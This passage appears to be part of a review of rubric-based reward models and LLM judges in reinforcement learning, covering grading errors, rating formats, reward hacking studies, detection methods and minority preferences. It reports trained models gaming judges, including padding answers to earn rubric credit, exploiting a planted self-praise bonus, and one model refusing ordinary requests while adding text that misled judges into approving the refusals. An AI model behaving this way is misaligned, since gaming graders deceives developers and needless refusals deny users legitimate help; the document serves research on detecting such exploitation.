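In an experiment listed by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after training with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and a Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards. Some of the apparent tolerance of grading errors may therefore reflect what Qwen models had already learned.

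Real grading errors aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that sometimes pass faulty programs. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points, but they did not spread, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

### Finer scores, critiques and batches

Most of these experiments used maths or code, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) used medical and scientific questions to test whether more accurate rubric grades produce better models. Zhang and colleagues trained two models with under 2 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and either a small judge (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) or a larger one (GPT-OSS-20B) graded them.

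In the standard procedure, the judge graded one criterion per call and wrote a critique before a yes/no verdict. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models on two test sets per subject, which gives 16 comparisons for each change.

| Change to the procedure | Trained models' scores | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | higher in 10 of 16 | higher in 3 of 8 settings |
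| Verdict before critique | best of three options in 12 of 16 | best of three options in 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | higher in 6 of 16 | lower in 7 of 8 |

For verdict before critique, the other two options were critique first and no critique.

A judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training diverged most clearly with ratings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings, but the models trained on its grades scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about one point out of 100. With the small judge, ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings, but the trained models scored higher in only three of eight comparisons.

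Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of ratings to fewer ties. With yes/no verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers to the same question received identical rewards, and ratings lowered that share in every setting. For example, two notices may both give the day and hours, one in its first line and the other in its last. Both would pass a yes/no criterion and earn the same reward, but ratings of 9 for the first and 6 for the second would train the model to favor the first.

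Ties can't be the whole explanation, though. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, tied pairs rose from 35% to 69%, but the trained model scored almost the same. The small judge also produced more ties when it gave its verdict before the critique, yet the models trained on those verdicts scored higher on every test.

The researchers suggest that a mistake in a weak judge's critique may lead it to the wrong verdict, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. But a critique written afterwards can't improve the verdict either, so asking for one should affect the verdict only by changing the prompt. With the small judge, however, giving the verdict before a critique did at least as well as giving a verdict alone on all eight tests. Either the prompt's wording has an effect, or some of these differences are due to chance. Sixteen coin tosses would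 produce ten or more heads 23% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, because each trained model appears in two of them.

The accuracy figures also have weaknesses. The correct labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from people, and GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained models. Accuracy on ratings is hard to compare with accuracy on yes/no verdicts because it gives partial credit, counting a rating one point off as 90% right. In repeat tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings did better in three of four comparisons, as did giving the verdict before the critique, and batching did better in two. No test used a model close in size to the leading models.

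Finer scores can also introduce errors. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that first gave half credit for partly satisfied criteria. Judges agreed less with experts and with each other on that middle category, so the developers stopped giving half credit for desirable features. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes how a judge can rank answers correctly on each criterion but still distort the criteria's weights. Suppose a judge scores a notice 0.9 with a telephone number and 0.1 without one, but scores a calm notice 0.6 and an alarming one 0.4. Both rankings are correct, but the telephone number counts four times as much as the tone, even if the rubric weights them equally.

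Adding up the verdicts also discards information. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical model that gives more weight to criteria that distinguish the current answers from one another. A model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Models that learned to satisfy the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

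Once a model has made most of its real improvements, chance errors will account for more of its new credits, so a rising share of errors doesn't prove exploitation. But the HealthBench results also suggest that the model got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward stayed high. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose until the end.

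The judges made mistakes similar to those in RuVerBench. They counted partly met criteria as fully met (36% of mistakes), gave credit for things the answer only implied or left out (35%), or accepted something merely related to the requirement (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge did not make up for a poor rubric. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, rating the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the model could raise its score by writing more. This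 looks like a specification error. However, judges without rubrics did poorly on RubricBench, so their preferences here may be unreliable, and only a comparison by people could settle which answers are better.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied exploitation with a known cause by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The bonus equalled the score the researchers counted as success on a task, so a model may need longer to find the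 subtler biases of ordinary judges.

Models trained on a judge's grades can score badly with a reference grader even when the judge agreed closely with that grader before training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, taught small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also graded the final models. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before scoring had an agreement of 0.88 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that did. Yet models trained with the larger judge scored well with it and badly with GPT-OSS-120B. Giving rubrics to a judge that did not reason raised its agreement to 0.90 but did not prevent this.

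Models trained with the smaller, reasoning judge also scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. But when the researchers read one model's answers, they found it refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. Similar text also misled GPT-4.1, and the model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark.

### Detecting exploitation

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation by how much the gap grows between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. A constant bias in either judge can't make this gap grow. But the gap may stay small if both judges share a weakness, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

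*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The paper recommends independently checking some of the answers and using the results to correct the training. In its experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Occasional checks may not be enough, however. Egashira and colleagues prevented most of the damage from a plateau by using the correct grader every tenth step, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse.

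Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger models to grade the answers. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. A peak is a useful reason to stop and check, but four runs are too few to show that the measure will work elsewhere.

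Using several judges can also help, depending on how the developer combines their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, training on several judges' scores beat training with the best single judge when confident judges got more weight and answers on which the judges strongly disagreed were left out, but not when the scores were simply averaged.

### Agreement ceilings and minority preferences

A low agreement ceiling doesn't prevent a model from learning what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer thorough ones, so the ceiling is 60%. If each reward comes from a random person's choice, short answers get an average reward of 0.6 and thorough ones get 0.4. The disagreement acts like random error with $J=0.2$, and with enough training the model will write short answers almost every time.

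A judge that reaches the ceiling on agreement with humans can still be unsafe to train on, because researchers measure agreement on a fixed set of answers and training produces new ones. The judge that accepts "call the office" could agree with them almost perfectly on the original notices.

Disagreement over two answers may also disappear when a model can write a third. The property managers disagreed about whether a missing telephone number was worse than a false warning, but all five might prefer a notice that included the number and left out the warning. A model in training can learn to write that notice, even though a judge choosing between Notices A and B can't pick it.

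Some preferences do conflict, and then training on the majority's choices fails the minority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful qualifications. A model that always answers directly satisfies the 60% and never the 40%. Mixing the styles 60–40 would match people's preferences only 52% of the time, but the minority would get their preferred style in 40% of answers. If the judge predicts the majority's choices more accurately, the trained model is more likely to always answer directly.

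The problem grows with the number of traits on which people differ. If people split 60–40 on each of three independent traits, a model that always follows the majority would match only 22% of them on all three.

Gârbacea argues that models should instead adapt to individual users within shared safety limits, and cites gains of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks. A developer using rubrics could keep criteria such as factual accuracy the same for everyone and let each user set the weights for length or tone. Personalisation requires information about each user, and Gârbacea acknowledges that it can isolate people from other views or help a model manipulate them.
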